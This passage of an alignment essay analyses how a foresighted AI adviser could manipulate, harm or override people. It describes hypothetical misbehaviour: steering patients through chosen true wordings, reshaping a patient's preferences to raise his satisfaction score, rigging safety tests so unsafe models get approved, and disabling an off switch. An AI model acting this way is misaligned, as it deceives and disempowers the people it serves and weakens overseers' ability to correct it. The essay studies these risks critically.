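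An economist's post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Bayesian persuasion*, relates the model to the dangers of persuasive AI. One concern raised in the discussion there is that probably no one could list all the relevant states of the world in most real cases. That is a fair objection to using the model to calculate what an AI system should say, but one simple case is enough to establish the point about truthfulness.

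### No wording leaves the patient alone

The medical adviser can steer in the same way as the prosecutor, by choosing which scans to order and which studies to look up. It can also steer through wording, which the prosecutor can't do because Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge responds only to evidence. She would not care whether she heard that 90% of patients survive the first month or that 10% die. Many real patients do respond to that difference, and the limit *p*/*t* doesn't apply to the effect of wording.

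Let *W* again be the set of true wordings that leave the man with a correct picture of the odds. If his choice depends on which of these the AI uses, then the AI also picks his treatment when it picks a wording. Giving both figures doesn't avoid this, because "both figures, survival first" is one of the wordings in *W*. Saying nothing doesn't avoid it either, because its result is also predictable.

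If the adviser chooses a wording at random, whoever writes the list of wordings steers the man instead, though less precisely. If three of the ten wordings on the list lead to surgery, he has a 30% chance of surgery. Adding four more that also lead to surgery raises his chance to 7/14, or 50%.

An AI adviser that can predict how each patient will react to different wordings can control how many choose surgery more precisely than a human doctor can. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that out of 1,000 patients, 500 will choose surgery and 300 will choose radiation whatever they hear, while the other 200 will go by the wording. Those 200 don't all react the same way, so a doctor who always gives survival figures might persuade 120 of them to choose surgery, for a total of 620 operations. The AI can choose the wording for each patient and get any total from 500 to 700, without saying anything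 false or giving anyone a false belief about the odds. No patient could discover this from his own conversation, because the account he heard was fair and accurate.

### Four rules for an honest adviser

The simplest rule developers could try is that the adviser must say nothing false. This rule excludes a lot of bad conduct and is fairly easy to check, but it allows statements that are true and misleading, such as that a surgeon has never lost a patient on the operating table. It would also allow the adviser to order only the tests likely to favour surgery and then report every result.

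A rule against causing false beliefs would forbid what that surgeon did. But it would still let the adviser choose a true wording to get the man with the tumour into surgery, and for some other patients it rules out every option. Suppose that if a woman hears any figure for deaths, she will conclude that she is certain to die, and if she doesn't hear one, she will conclude that the operation is perfectly safe. No explanation that she has time for will correct both mistakes. Nobody blames a human doctor for a misunderstanding he could not have foreseen, so people have rarely needed a rule for a speaker who foresees all of them. An adviser that does foresee them must either break this rule or decide, without any help from it, which false belief is less bad.

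Another possible rule allows only influence that the listener would accept if the adviser disclosed it. This fits the idea that manipulation is covert, and it would forbid much of what Iago does. But "accept" is ambiguous. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge accepts the prosecutor's influence in the sense that she knows everything about his test and convicts anyway, yet she would much rather have had the investigation that reveals everything. The rule can also wrongly allow manipulation, since a devoted cult follower might approve of everything the leader did to win him over precisely because it worked. And an adviser that can predict how the listener would react to each way of disclosing its influence may find that he would accept it under one description but object to it under another.

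The last candidate rule, that the adviser must not model the listener's reactions, would often leave people confused and would not be enough to prevent steering. It is meant to make the adviser as ignorant as an ordinary doctor, so that our ordinary concept of honest advice fits it again. But good doctors do think about how patients will react. They notice when a man takes "five-year survival" to mean that he has five years to live, or when he is too frightened to take anything in and should come back tomorrow. Steering would still be possible because a system trained on conversations and rewarded whenever a patient chose surgery could learn habits of speech that lead to surgery, without ever forming an explicit prediction about anyone.

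A narrower version seems better, in which the adviser could predict misunderstandings to prevent them, but not choose its wording based on which treatment the patient would then pick. It might also tell patients what it can predict, and explain the odds to everyone in one standard way that doctors and patients had agreed on. I expect this would satisfy most people most of the time.

A hard case remains when the adviser knows that the standard wording will lead this man to a treatment he will bitterly regret, and that another true wording would not. Using the standard wording protects him from being steered on purpose, but a friend with the same knowledge might well speak up. Whether the adviser should do so depends partly on what counts as helping him.

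### How persuasive AI systems are now

Today's AI systems are already very persuasive, although nobody has shown that they can predict an individual's choice as the imagined adviser can. Early systems were on average no more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer systems with some of the best human persuaders the researchers could find. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

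In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI system. They measured persuasion by how much further opinions moved than after a chat with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic.

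| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 human debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims than before, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average.

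The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

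This makes the result hard to classify. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with giving people reasons, and the AI gave more reasons than anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why the number of claims mattered. Each claim may have added a little, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the argument that a particular person found convincing. Both look like ordinary persuasion. But people may also have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which is closer to trickery. Worryingly, people could hardly tell good information from bad. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

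In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people answered about their political opinions, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers exchanging written messages with strangers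 about questions with little at stake for them. Someone choosing a cancer treatment might resist persuasion more, or might resist it less because he trusts an adviser he has consulted for years.

So the experiments support only part of the worry about the medical adviser. They show that a system told to persuade people with information can shift opinions more than expert humans can, but not that it can predict what each true sentence will make a given person do. A ban on modelling the listener wouldn't stop a system from persuading people with information, because it can produce 37 claims in 14 minutes without knowing anything about the reader.

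### Whether a mistake about manipulation could be catastrophic

Carlsmith uses manipulation as his main example of a concept that AI systems could extend wrongly with permanent and disastrous results. He finds it plausible that people, on reflection, care so much about not being manipulated that systematic manipulation of humanity by AI systems would be an existential catastrophe. Yet people have only a rough idea of what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing clearly does, but emotional rhetoric may or may not. He expects capable systems to gain far more power to predict and control people's reactions than parents have over children or advertisers over customers. Even a system sincerely trying to avoid manipulation would then constantly face cases that people have never had to judge. It often could not ask people about these cases, partly because the wording of its question would steer their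 answer.

One reply is Carlsmith's own point that nobody needs a theory to condemn the most dangerous acts, which he calls, in Holden Karnofsky's phrase, "Pretty Obviously Unintended and Dangerous Behavior". If developers can reliably prevent those acts, the remaining mistakes will mostly be borderline cases, such as a slightly emotional appeal, which people have always lived with. The effects faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, which also supports this reply by suggesting that a single conversation that crosses the line does not usually change someone for good.

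I find the reply convincing for single conversations but much less convincing for thousands of them. People may talk to the same system every day, and the researchers have not tested whether repeated conversations make the effects last or add up. If a system leans the same way with everyone, each conversation may look innocent while public opinion shifts substantially, as the number of operations did among the 1,000 imaginary patients. Mistakes about manipulation are also unusually hard to correct, because the people who would have to notice them are the ones being influenced.

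The clear and unclear cases also overlap somewhat. Carlsmith mentions that a system might begin with a commitment to honesty, reflect on it, conclude that it was misguided or outweighed, and start deceiving people. The deception would be easy to condemn, but it would result from philosophical reasoning that people did not endorse.

This problem is more pressing because researchers already have to rely on AI systems while they work on making later ones safe. Suppose such a system helps choose the safety tests for new models, reports every result truthfully, and aims to get as many models as possible approved. If 300 of 1,000 proposed models are safe and the researchers approve any model that is at least 50% likely to be safe, the system is in the prosecutor's position and can get 600 approved, half of them unsafe. If the researchers require 95%, by the same formula it can get at most 315 approved,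 15 of them unsafe.

A high standard of proof therefore protects them even if nobody has worked out what manipulation is. But the formula assumes that the researchers know how the system chose its tests and draw the right conclusions from the results. The participants who could not tell when their partner was making things up were far from meeting these assumptions.

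## Harm and help when the AI foresees more than people do

The medical adviser may foresee much more than how a patient will react to its words. Suppose the man with the tumour needs a scan and could come on Tuesday or Wednesday. If he drives in on Tuesday, he will hold up a cyclist for a few seconds, and a lorry will hit her at the next junction. A receptionist who books Tuesday has done nothing wrong, because nobody could expect a receptionist to foresee the collision. An adviser that foresees it does not have that excuse and should surely book Wednesday.

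The cyclist is an easy case because saving her has no downside. But an adviser that foresees her accident can probably foresee many other effects of each booking, and perhaps someone else will die if the man comes on Wednesday. As with Armstrong's system that could predict how a future employee would spend his salary, ignorance is no longer an excuse that limits what counts as harm. Unless people find a new limit, "harm" will cover a huge number of ordinary acts.

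### Two treatments with the same survival rate

On the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a formula for this comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are the same, but the researchers say doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

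They assume that patients who would recover without treatment are just as likely to be allergic as the rest. Of every hundred patients, Treatment 2 then kills ten who would have lived without treatment and ten who would have died anyway.

| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

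Let *U* be how well off the person is. The expected harm of an action is the expected value of max(0, *U* without the action − *U* with it), which counts only cases where the action leaves the person worse off. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the overall gain, which is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1), so a system that uses only the overall gain will rank them equally. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting *λ* times the harm, where *λ* is the extra weight given to a harm over an equal benefit, and any *λ* above zero favours treatment 1.

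Survival rates alone can't reveal this difference, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. If everyone allergic to treatment 2 would have recovered without it, the treatment would kill 20 people in a hundred, but if all of them would have died anyway, it would kill none. A trial would find 80% survival in either case. To estimate the harm, a system needs some understanding of how the treatments work.

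This matters for training, because developers usually base rewards on a system's actions and their outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that for any such reward, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that the best-rewarded behaviour is needlessly harmful. Retraining the system with the same reward after the change doesn't help. The proof doesn't show how likely such a change is, but the difference in harm can be large. In their model of an antipsychotic drug, based on trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

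### Which alternative to compare with

The verdict on the two treatments depends on comparing them with no treatment. Richens and colleagues call this baseline the default action, and whoever uses their formula has to choose it. If Alice keeps her own golf clubs, she has not harmed Bob, though he would have liked them. But if she works in a golf shop and keeps clubs that Bob has already paid for, she has harmed him. The formula gives the right answer in both cases only because someone has first decided what Bob could expect from her.

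Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead. On their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves him below that level and if doing this, rather than something else, caused the outcome he got rather than a better one. They also use a more elaborate notion of causing. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died without the heart attack too, so a simple comparison implies that it did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so it harmed him. (Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with an extended version of their formula.)

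The two definitions disagree about treatment 1. Richens and colleagues point out that their rivals' approach counts it as harmful, because some patients who die after treatment 1 would have survived treatment 2. On the paper's figures, 20 in every hundred patients die after treatment 1, and 16 of them would have survived treatment 2, since 80% are not allergic to it. But 16 of the 20 who die after treatment 2 would also have survived treatment 1. If the default level is survival and both treatments are available, each harms 16 patients in a hundred, and the difference that mattered to doctors disappears.

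Beckers and colleagues could restore it, because they allow the default level to vary with the circumstances. If the default for each patient is whatever would have happened without treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms ten. They object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, if medical guidelines set the default action, a doctor who follows them can't harm anyone, even a patient who dies of a rare allergy to the recommended drug. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that in this case one should compare the drug with no treatment. So both definitions can give sensible answers, but only if someone first chooses a sensible default.

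That choice becomes harder when the doctor can foresee more. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a criticism of the approach, points out that nobody can know before prescribing antibiotics for latent tuberculosis whether they will harm the particular patient. The AI adviser might know. If it can tell in advance who will recover without treatment, who will not respond to treatment 1 and who is allergic to treatment 2, it can save everyone except the 4% of patients (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) for whom nothing works. So 96 patients in a hundred could survive instead of 80.

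If this adviser gives everyone treatment 1 anyway, it harms nobody compared with no treatment, but it lets 16 patients die whom it knew how to save. Richens and colleagues accept that a doctor who could see all the relevant facts about a patient might have to take the best action every time. An ordinary doctor who prescribes treatment 1 is choosing the safer drug, but if the adviser did the same, many people would say that it had harmed those 16 patients.

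Having more options has a similar effect. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. This injures its driver, Bob, but less severely than hitting the other car would have. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, the manufacturer can argue that it was right to cause the smaller injury. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the stationary car. The definition doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about which options to count. An AI system that can do thousands of things will nearly always have had an option that was better for somebody.

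### An argument for doing almost nothing

Harms that reach strangers through long chains of events raise a larger problem. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that common views about harm imply that people should do as little as possible. They consider this conclusion absurd and use it to challenge those views. The final version appeared in a philosophy journal as Mogensen and MacAskill (2021).

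The argument begins with a drive to the supermarket, which slightly delays other people on the road. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different person will then be born and affect the timing of further births. Some of these new people will cause fatal accidents, and others will replace people who would have caused such accidents. Over the centuries, the drive may cause and prevent thousands of deaths.

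The driver has no reason to expect more deaths than rescues, so she could ignore both if they counted equally. But many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them. Suppose causing a death counts twice as heavily as preventing one. If the drive causes 100 deaths and prevents 100, the total is 100 − 2 × 100 = −100, which far outweighs the benefit of getting a pint of milk. Staying at home also changes who lives and dies, but she only allows those deaths, so they get no extra weight. The same reasoning counts against saving a drowning child, because the child's life will have even larger effects than the drive.

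MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. Each roll earns you a dollar, but it also either saves a life or kills someone, with about equal probability. They expect people who hold the common views about harm to refuse to roll, yet on those views, anyone who goes out is doing the equivalent of rolling the dice.

### Which replies survive foresight

The philosopher James Lenman gives the most natural reply, that effects don't ordinarily matter if even an ideally conscientious human could not have foreseen them. MacAskill and Mogensen object that there is no sensible line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects. Suppose people could ignore any effect whose probability is below some threshold. Someone is about to press a button that brings her a small benefit, and its chance of killing one person is just below the threshold. If she then learns that it has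 the same chance of killing a million people instead, she obviously has to reconsider, so the threshold can't be the same for every harm.

Lenman's reply fails for any effect that a system does foresee, even if the reply works for humans. Taken literally, it would excuse the system for everything a human could not have foreseen, including the cyclist's death, and hardly anyone would accept that.

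Another reply is that the drive was fair to everybody, because each person was as likely to gain from its distant effects as to lose, so nobody could reasonably object in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of an ambulance designed to run over a pedestrian whenever this would save a greater number of patients on board. It might improve everyone's chances of survival, but they think it would still be wrong for a town to use it. Even if their objection fails, foresight weakens the reply, which depends on not knowing who will lose. Once the adviser knows what will happen on Tuesday, the cyclist has a good reason to object to that booking.

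Some philosophers hold that a person doesn't do harm, in the relevant sense, when the harm comes about through someone else's free choice. This view applies even when the person foresees the harm. MacAskill and Mogensen's counterexample is an arms dealer who can sell weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them to murder civilians and will buy them elsewhere if the dealer refuses. Most people think the dealer should refuse. A system that can predict what everyone will do with its help would often be in the dealer's position. People might still hold it less responsible than the person who uses its help to do harm, so that person's free choice may reduce the system's responsibility without removing it.

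The reply that doing nothing may be a way of doing harm gets stronger with foresight. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie still until she suffocates, you have done more than allow her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen regard such cases as unusual, but admit they are not certain that their argument favours sitting still. A system that can foresee who will die if it stops can't easily treat stopping as neutral, which complicates any plan to have systems stop when they are unsure.

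MacAskill and Mogensen think the best way out is to act so as to improve the very long-term future. This avoids paralysis but makes morality very demanding. Foresight should make this way out easier to take, because it lets a system choose actions with more good effects than bad ones. The forum post *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* explains how common views about harm can permit such actions. On these views, killing one person to save three is wrong because the benefit is too small relative to the harm, but killing one to save billions is permissible.

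Partial foresight may not be enough, however. Suppose an action would prevent 20 deaths that the adviser can foresee, but would also cause 100 deaths and prevent 100 others that it can't foresee. If causing a death again counts twice as much as preventing one, the total is 20 + 100 − 200 = −80. So a system that foresees only some of the effects of its actions can lose the excuse of ignorance long before it can show that those actions do more good than harm.

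People also probably wouldn't want an adviser that treated each appointment as a chance to improve the next thousand years. It might be more acceptable to hold the AI responsible only for serious harms that it can predict with confidence and prevent with little sacrifice, such as the cyclist's death. The required confidence would have to fall as the harm gets worse, or the rule wouldn't cover the button. People would still have to decide how much confidence to require and how much sacrifice to expect.

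### Three ways of helping a patient

An adviser that harms nobody still has to know what would help. Helping a person can mean doing what they ask, what they would want if they were informed, or what is good for them. When the helper knows little more than the person being helped, these are usually the same, or become the same after a short conversation.

Suppose the man with the tumour asks for radiation. The adviser then sees on his scans that radiation will give him two years at most, while surgery will probably give him ten or more. If he knew this, he would want surgery, which also seems better for him. The adviser can tell him, and he can change his request.

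Now suppose the adviser also predicts that surgery will leave his hand too weak to play the cello, and that he will grieve for a year and then be happier than he is today. He would still rather have two years with his cello than ten without it, even if he were told all this. His informed choice is now radiation again, though surgery may well be better for him. A human doctor would rarely face this conflict so starkly, because she could not be sure that he would recover from the loss. Her uncertainty gives her a good reason to leave the decision to him, which the adviser doesn't have.

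With an even larger gap, the adviser can no longer inform him properly. It can tell him its prediction, but the evidence might be a pattern in millions of medical records that he could not follow in a lifetime. "What he would want if informed" is then a guess about an imaginary man who understands everything the adviser does, similar to the guesses Conitzer's council makes about ants. The adviser could overrule him based on that guess, and he could not check whether the guess was right.

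Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, argue that an AI system that replaces someone's value judgments with its own risks disempowering that person, even if it means well. This counts against operating on the cellist for his own good. But they don't think a system should satisfy every request, because they distinguish the values that guide a person across many situations from passing preferences. They also make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first. Their view fits the cellist's case well, since music has presumably mattered to him for most of his life, but it is harder to apply to someone whose values are still changing.

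### Preferences that the system can change

The system itself may change people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this mathematically. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made step by step, a system in state *s* takes action *a*, reaches a new state *s′* and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). The function *R* never changes, so the standard model treats human preferences as fixed. The paper replaces *R* with a family of functions *R_θ*, where *θ* stands for a person's preferences at the time. The system's actions can influence *θ*, and the same step can receive different rewards under different values of *θ*.

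This can go wrong in the cellist's case. Suppose the adviser could make him care much less about music by talking to him for a few weeks about his family and his garden. The invented scores below show how good he would consider each outcome, from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | By his present preferences | By his changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation, two years with the cello | 7 | 4 |
| Surgery, a long life without it | 3 | 9 |

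If the adviser leaves the patient's preferences alone and he has radiation, he will rate the outcome 7. If it changes his preferences and he has surgery, he will rate the outcome 9. An adviser trained to make patients as satisfied as possible would therefore change his preferences, even though he would rate the result 3 by the preferences he had when he first asked for advice. The paper warns more generally that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change.

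Judging everything by a person's original preferences would prevent this, but it would also rule out some of the best help people give one another. A man addicted to gambling may later be very glad that someone talked him out of it, even if he resisted at the time. The adviser can't easily stay neutral here, just as it couldn't when choosing its wording. Someone has to decide which changes in preferences are acceptable, and asking the person afterwards won't settle it, because the answer will reflect the new preferences.

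### What happens in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, a team whose lead authors worked at Anthropic, looked for signs that current AI systems already have harmful effects of this kind. They used language models to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that his beliefs about it are false, his value judgments are not really his own, or his actions don't fit his values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion, decided who was right in a quarrel, or wrote every message that someone sent to a partner.

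Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% in those about health, compared with less than 1% in those about software development.

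These figures are rough. The model that rated the conversations came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so this is a lenient test. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation and usually could not tell what the person did next. They found signs that someone had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people had sent a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

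To find out how people felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, in all three kinds. They also became more common over the year. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but one possibility is that different people had started leaving ratings.

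Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people prefer, then use it to train the assistant. If users like disempowering answers, the preference model might encourage such answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and had the preference model choose the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. The training had apparently removed most of the raw ratings' bias towards disempowering answers, but had not taught the model to avoid them.

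Few of these problems arose because Claude knew more than the user. Most often it agreed too readily with what people already believed, or claimed to know what a partner was thinking after hearing one side of the story, so the study is weak evidence of how a system with real foresight would behave. Better predictions might prevent many of these mistakes but also give people more reason to let the system decide. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deferring to someone as disempowering in itself, and patients reasonably defer to their doctors. But doctors have ethical training and professional rules to protect patients who can't judge their advice.

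The ratings also show that people's own reactions may do little to protect them. Conversations in which people had acted against their values received far fewer thumbs up than average, partly because those people often said they regretted what they had done. But conversations in which people had come to believe something false received more thumbs up than average, and most of these people went on believing it.

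## Why asking a human may not settle the matter

A developer receives a rating only after the conversation, when the person may already believe something false. A system that is unsure whether an action counts as harmful or manipulative could ask someone first, and Carlsmith thinks systems that aren't trying to escape human control will often be able to. If the medical adviser can't tell whether a patient wants to hear about the early deaths, one question will usually settle it. The cases are harder when a system sincerely seeks guidance but can't get any that helps.

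### A million bots

Some situations may be too complicated to explain. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligent system that must decide whether interacting with a million bots through a highly complex data structure counts as manipulation. Suppose everyone in a large city uses a personal assistant program, and the million programs share a record of what each has told its user and how the user reacted. Each program uses this record to adjust its advice. No message is false or pushy, but together they change where people live and how they vote. The system that maintains the record could tell the mayor that the assistants learn from one another to give more useful advice, or that they jointly shift votes. Both summaries are true, but she would probably approve after hearing the first and object after hearing the second, and neither includes the details she would need for a considered judgment.

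People do approve things they can't follow, such as an antifungal drug, because they can judge the result. Judging the result helps the mayor less, because whether the assistants manipulated anybody depends on how people came to vote as they did, which she can't follow.

### A patient under anaesthetic

In other cases a human could understand the question, but there is no time to ask it or no way to reach the right person. Suppose the man who plays the cello has agreed to surgery after all, and the surgeon finds that the tumour surrounds a nerve he needs for his left hand. She can cut the nerve and remove the whole tumour, or save the nerve and leave some of the tumour behind. The AI system assisting her has a minute to make a recommendation, and the man is unconscious. Before the operation he said, "Save my hand if you can." He was thinking of the risks his doctor had listed, and this wasn't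 one of them. The system has to decide whether "if you can" still applies when it predicts that saving the hand will shorten his life by eight years.

More questions before the operation would have covered more cases, though no list covers them all. There can also be too many decisions to review. If a system makes a million decisions a day and each takes a person one minute to review, reviewing them all would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. The system could ask only about the doubtful cases, and researchers have designed algorithms that decide when to ask. But it would then not ask about a case it had confidently misjudged.

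### One act, two questions

The remaining obstacle is the one most specific to systems that can predict people. Carlsmith points out that a system may be able to predict that a person will answer A if it presents the question one way and B if it presents it another way. If the system is asking whether something counts as manipulation, choosing how to explain the situation raises the same question.

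The medical adviser, for example, might ask the patient's doctor whether it may choose its wording based on which treatment the patient will then pick. It could phrase the question as "May I explain the options in the way that will leave him least likely to regret his choice?" or as "May I pick the words that will get him to agree to surgery?" In this patient's case, both questions accurately describe the same act, but the adviser predicts that the doctor will say yes to the first and no to the second.

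A sensible remedy is for the adviser to show the person both questions and the answers it expects her to give. She could then consider why the same act seems acceptable under one description but not the other, and her answer would be worth more than either of the first two. That answer might still depend on which question came first or which example the adviser used. Sometimes, though, the adviser will predict that she would give the same answer however it worded the question, and then asking her works. So although the adviser's ability to predict her answers causes the problem, it can also help identify the cases where wording matters, provided the adviser can tell fairly well which wordings are reasonable.

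### What counts as informed and uncoerced

The adviser could go by the answer the doctor would give if she were properly informed and free from pressure. Armstrong discusses this idea as the "uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human". He thinks the phrase means something, but that nobody has defined it formally and nobody could do so in advance for every situation that might arise.

Someone has to choose what an "informed" human is told. Armstrong asks whether a system should mention the suffering of insects, or of language models, when it describes the effects of a plan. If it has worked out that insects feel pain, it might include their pain among the harms the plan would cause, or first explain how it reached that conclusion. Few people have a settled view on which would be right. Armstrong also asks what a system should do if an accurate explanation now would make later situations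 harder to understand.

"Uncoerced" is no easier to define, because ordinary life is full of social, economic and emotional pressure. People also wouldn't want a system to take over the world just to make sure they were well informed and under no pressure when it asked. The definition therefore soon has to include other values. Armstrong, like many researchers, had hoped to split alignment into separate parts. He takes this as a sign that the parts don't stay separate when a powerful system faces a new situation.

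He thinks a definition can't come first, mainly because people's present standards for pressure and trickery fit the kinds they know. There will be circumstances for which people have no standard yet, and a system that followed their present standards perfectly could steer them into those circumstances without counting it as pressure or trickery.

Hospitals and courts manage quite well with a notion of informed consent that nobody has defined for all possible futures, but they rely on people to extend it when a new treatment appears. A system that asks for consent in a situation nobody has met must extend the notion itself, and human feedback was supposed to make that unnecessary. This difference weakens the objection that Armstrong is asking too much, though he accepts part of it. He says that even without a single best way to get informed feedback, many ways are terrible and some are clearly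 better than others.

### When deferring pays

Deference, or leaving a decision to a human, can still be the better choice when the human knows very little. For example, suppose an action is worth +10 in 60% of cases and −8 in the other 40%, while not acting is worth 0. Only the AI system can tell the two kinds of case apart. A human who can't tell them apart will approve the action every time, since on average it does more good than harm.

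| Who decides | Good cases (60%) | Bad cases (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed human | +10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| AI that judges rightly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| AI that has "good" the wrong way round | 0 | −8 | −3.2 |

Let *q* be the probability that the AI has extended the concept "good" backwards, so that it acts in exactly the bad cases. Letting it decide is worth (1 − *q*) × 6 − *q* × 3.2 on average, or 6 − 9.2*q*. This falls below the human's 2.8 once *q* exceeds 3.2/9.2, or about 0.35, so with these numbers people should let the AI decide unless *q* is higher than that.

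The AI's own estimate of *q* is in doubt. If it has the concept backwards, it will judge its past decisions by the same concept and find them excellent, so people can learn little from its confidence. They would need separate evidence, such as its record on cases they can judge for themselves, but those may be unlike the cases in which it knows more than they do. Having the AI tell the human which kind of case this is doesn't help if she can't check what it says, because following its advice then has the same average value as letting it act.

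Larger possible losses favour deference, but only if they lead the human to refuse. If the loss is *L* instead of 8, the uninformed human approves until *L* reaches 15, where approving gives an average of zero. Until then she suffers the larger loss in every bad case, so the value of *q* at which deference becomes better rises from 0.35 to 0.5. Beyond 15 she refuses every time and gets 0, so deference is better once *q* exceeds 6/(6 + 0.4*L*). This is about 0.13 for a loss of 100 and about 0.015 for a loss of 1,000. When a mistake could be catastrophic, even a small doubt about the AI's concept makes it better to defer to a human who understands nothing of the matter, provided she refuses.

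### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the choice between acting and deferring as a simple game. A robot wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Let *U* be the action's value to the human, and let switching the robot off be worth 0. A rational human who knows *U* allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). That can't be lower than the average of *U*, which is the value of acting at once, or lower than 0.

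So the robot never gains by disabling its off switch, and it gains by leaving the switch alone whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the human in the numerical example were the one who could tell the cases apart, waiting would be worth 6, acting at once 2.8 and switching off 0.

The argument needs a robot that is uncertain and a human who judges well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on his own. It would be irresponsible to show him a big red off switch, because the car knows well enough what it should do and he couldn't recognize a fault in its driving. They also work out the case of a human who makes mistakes, assuming that the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The gain from waiting is then

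Δ = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*,

where *c* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and *r* is how much more likely she becomes, on average, to allow the action as its true value rises. The gain shrinks if the robot is surer of itself or if her decision depends less on what the action is really worth. A system that knows much more than its overseers may well be in both positions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

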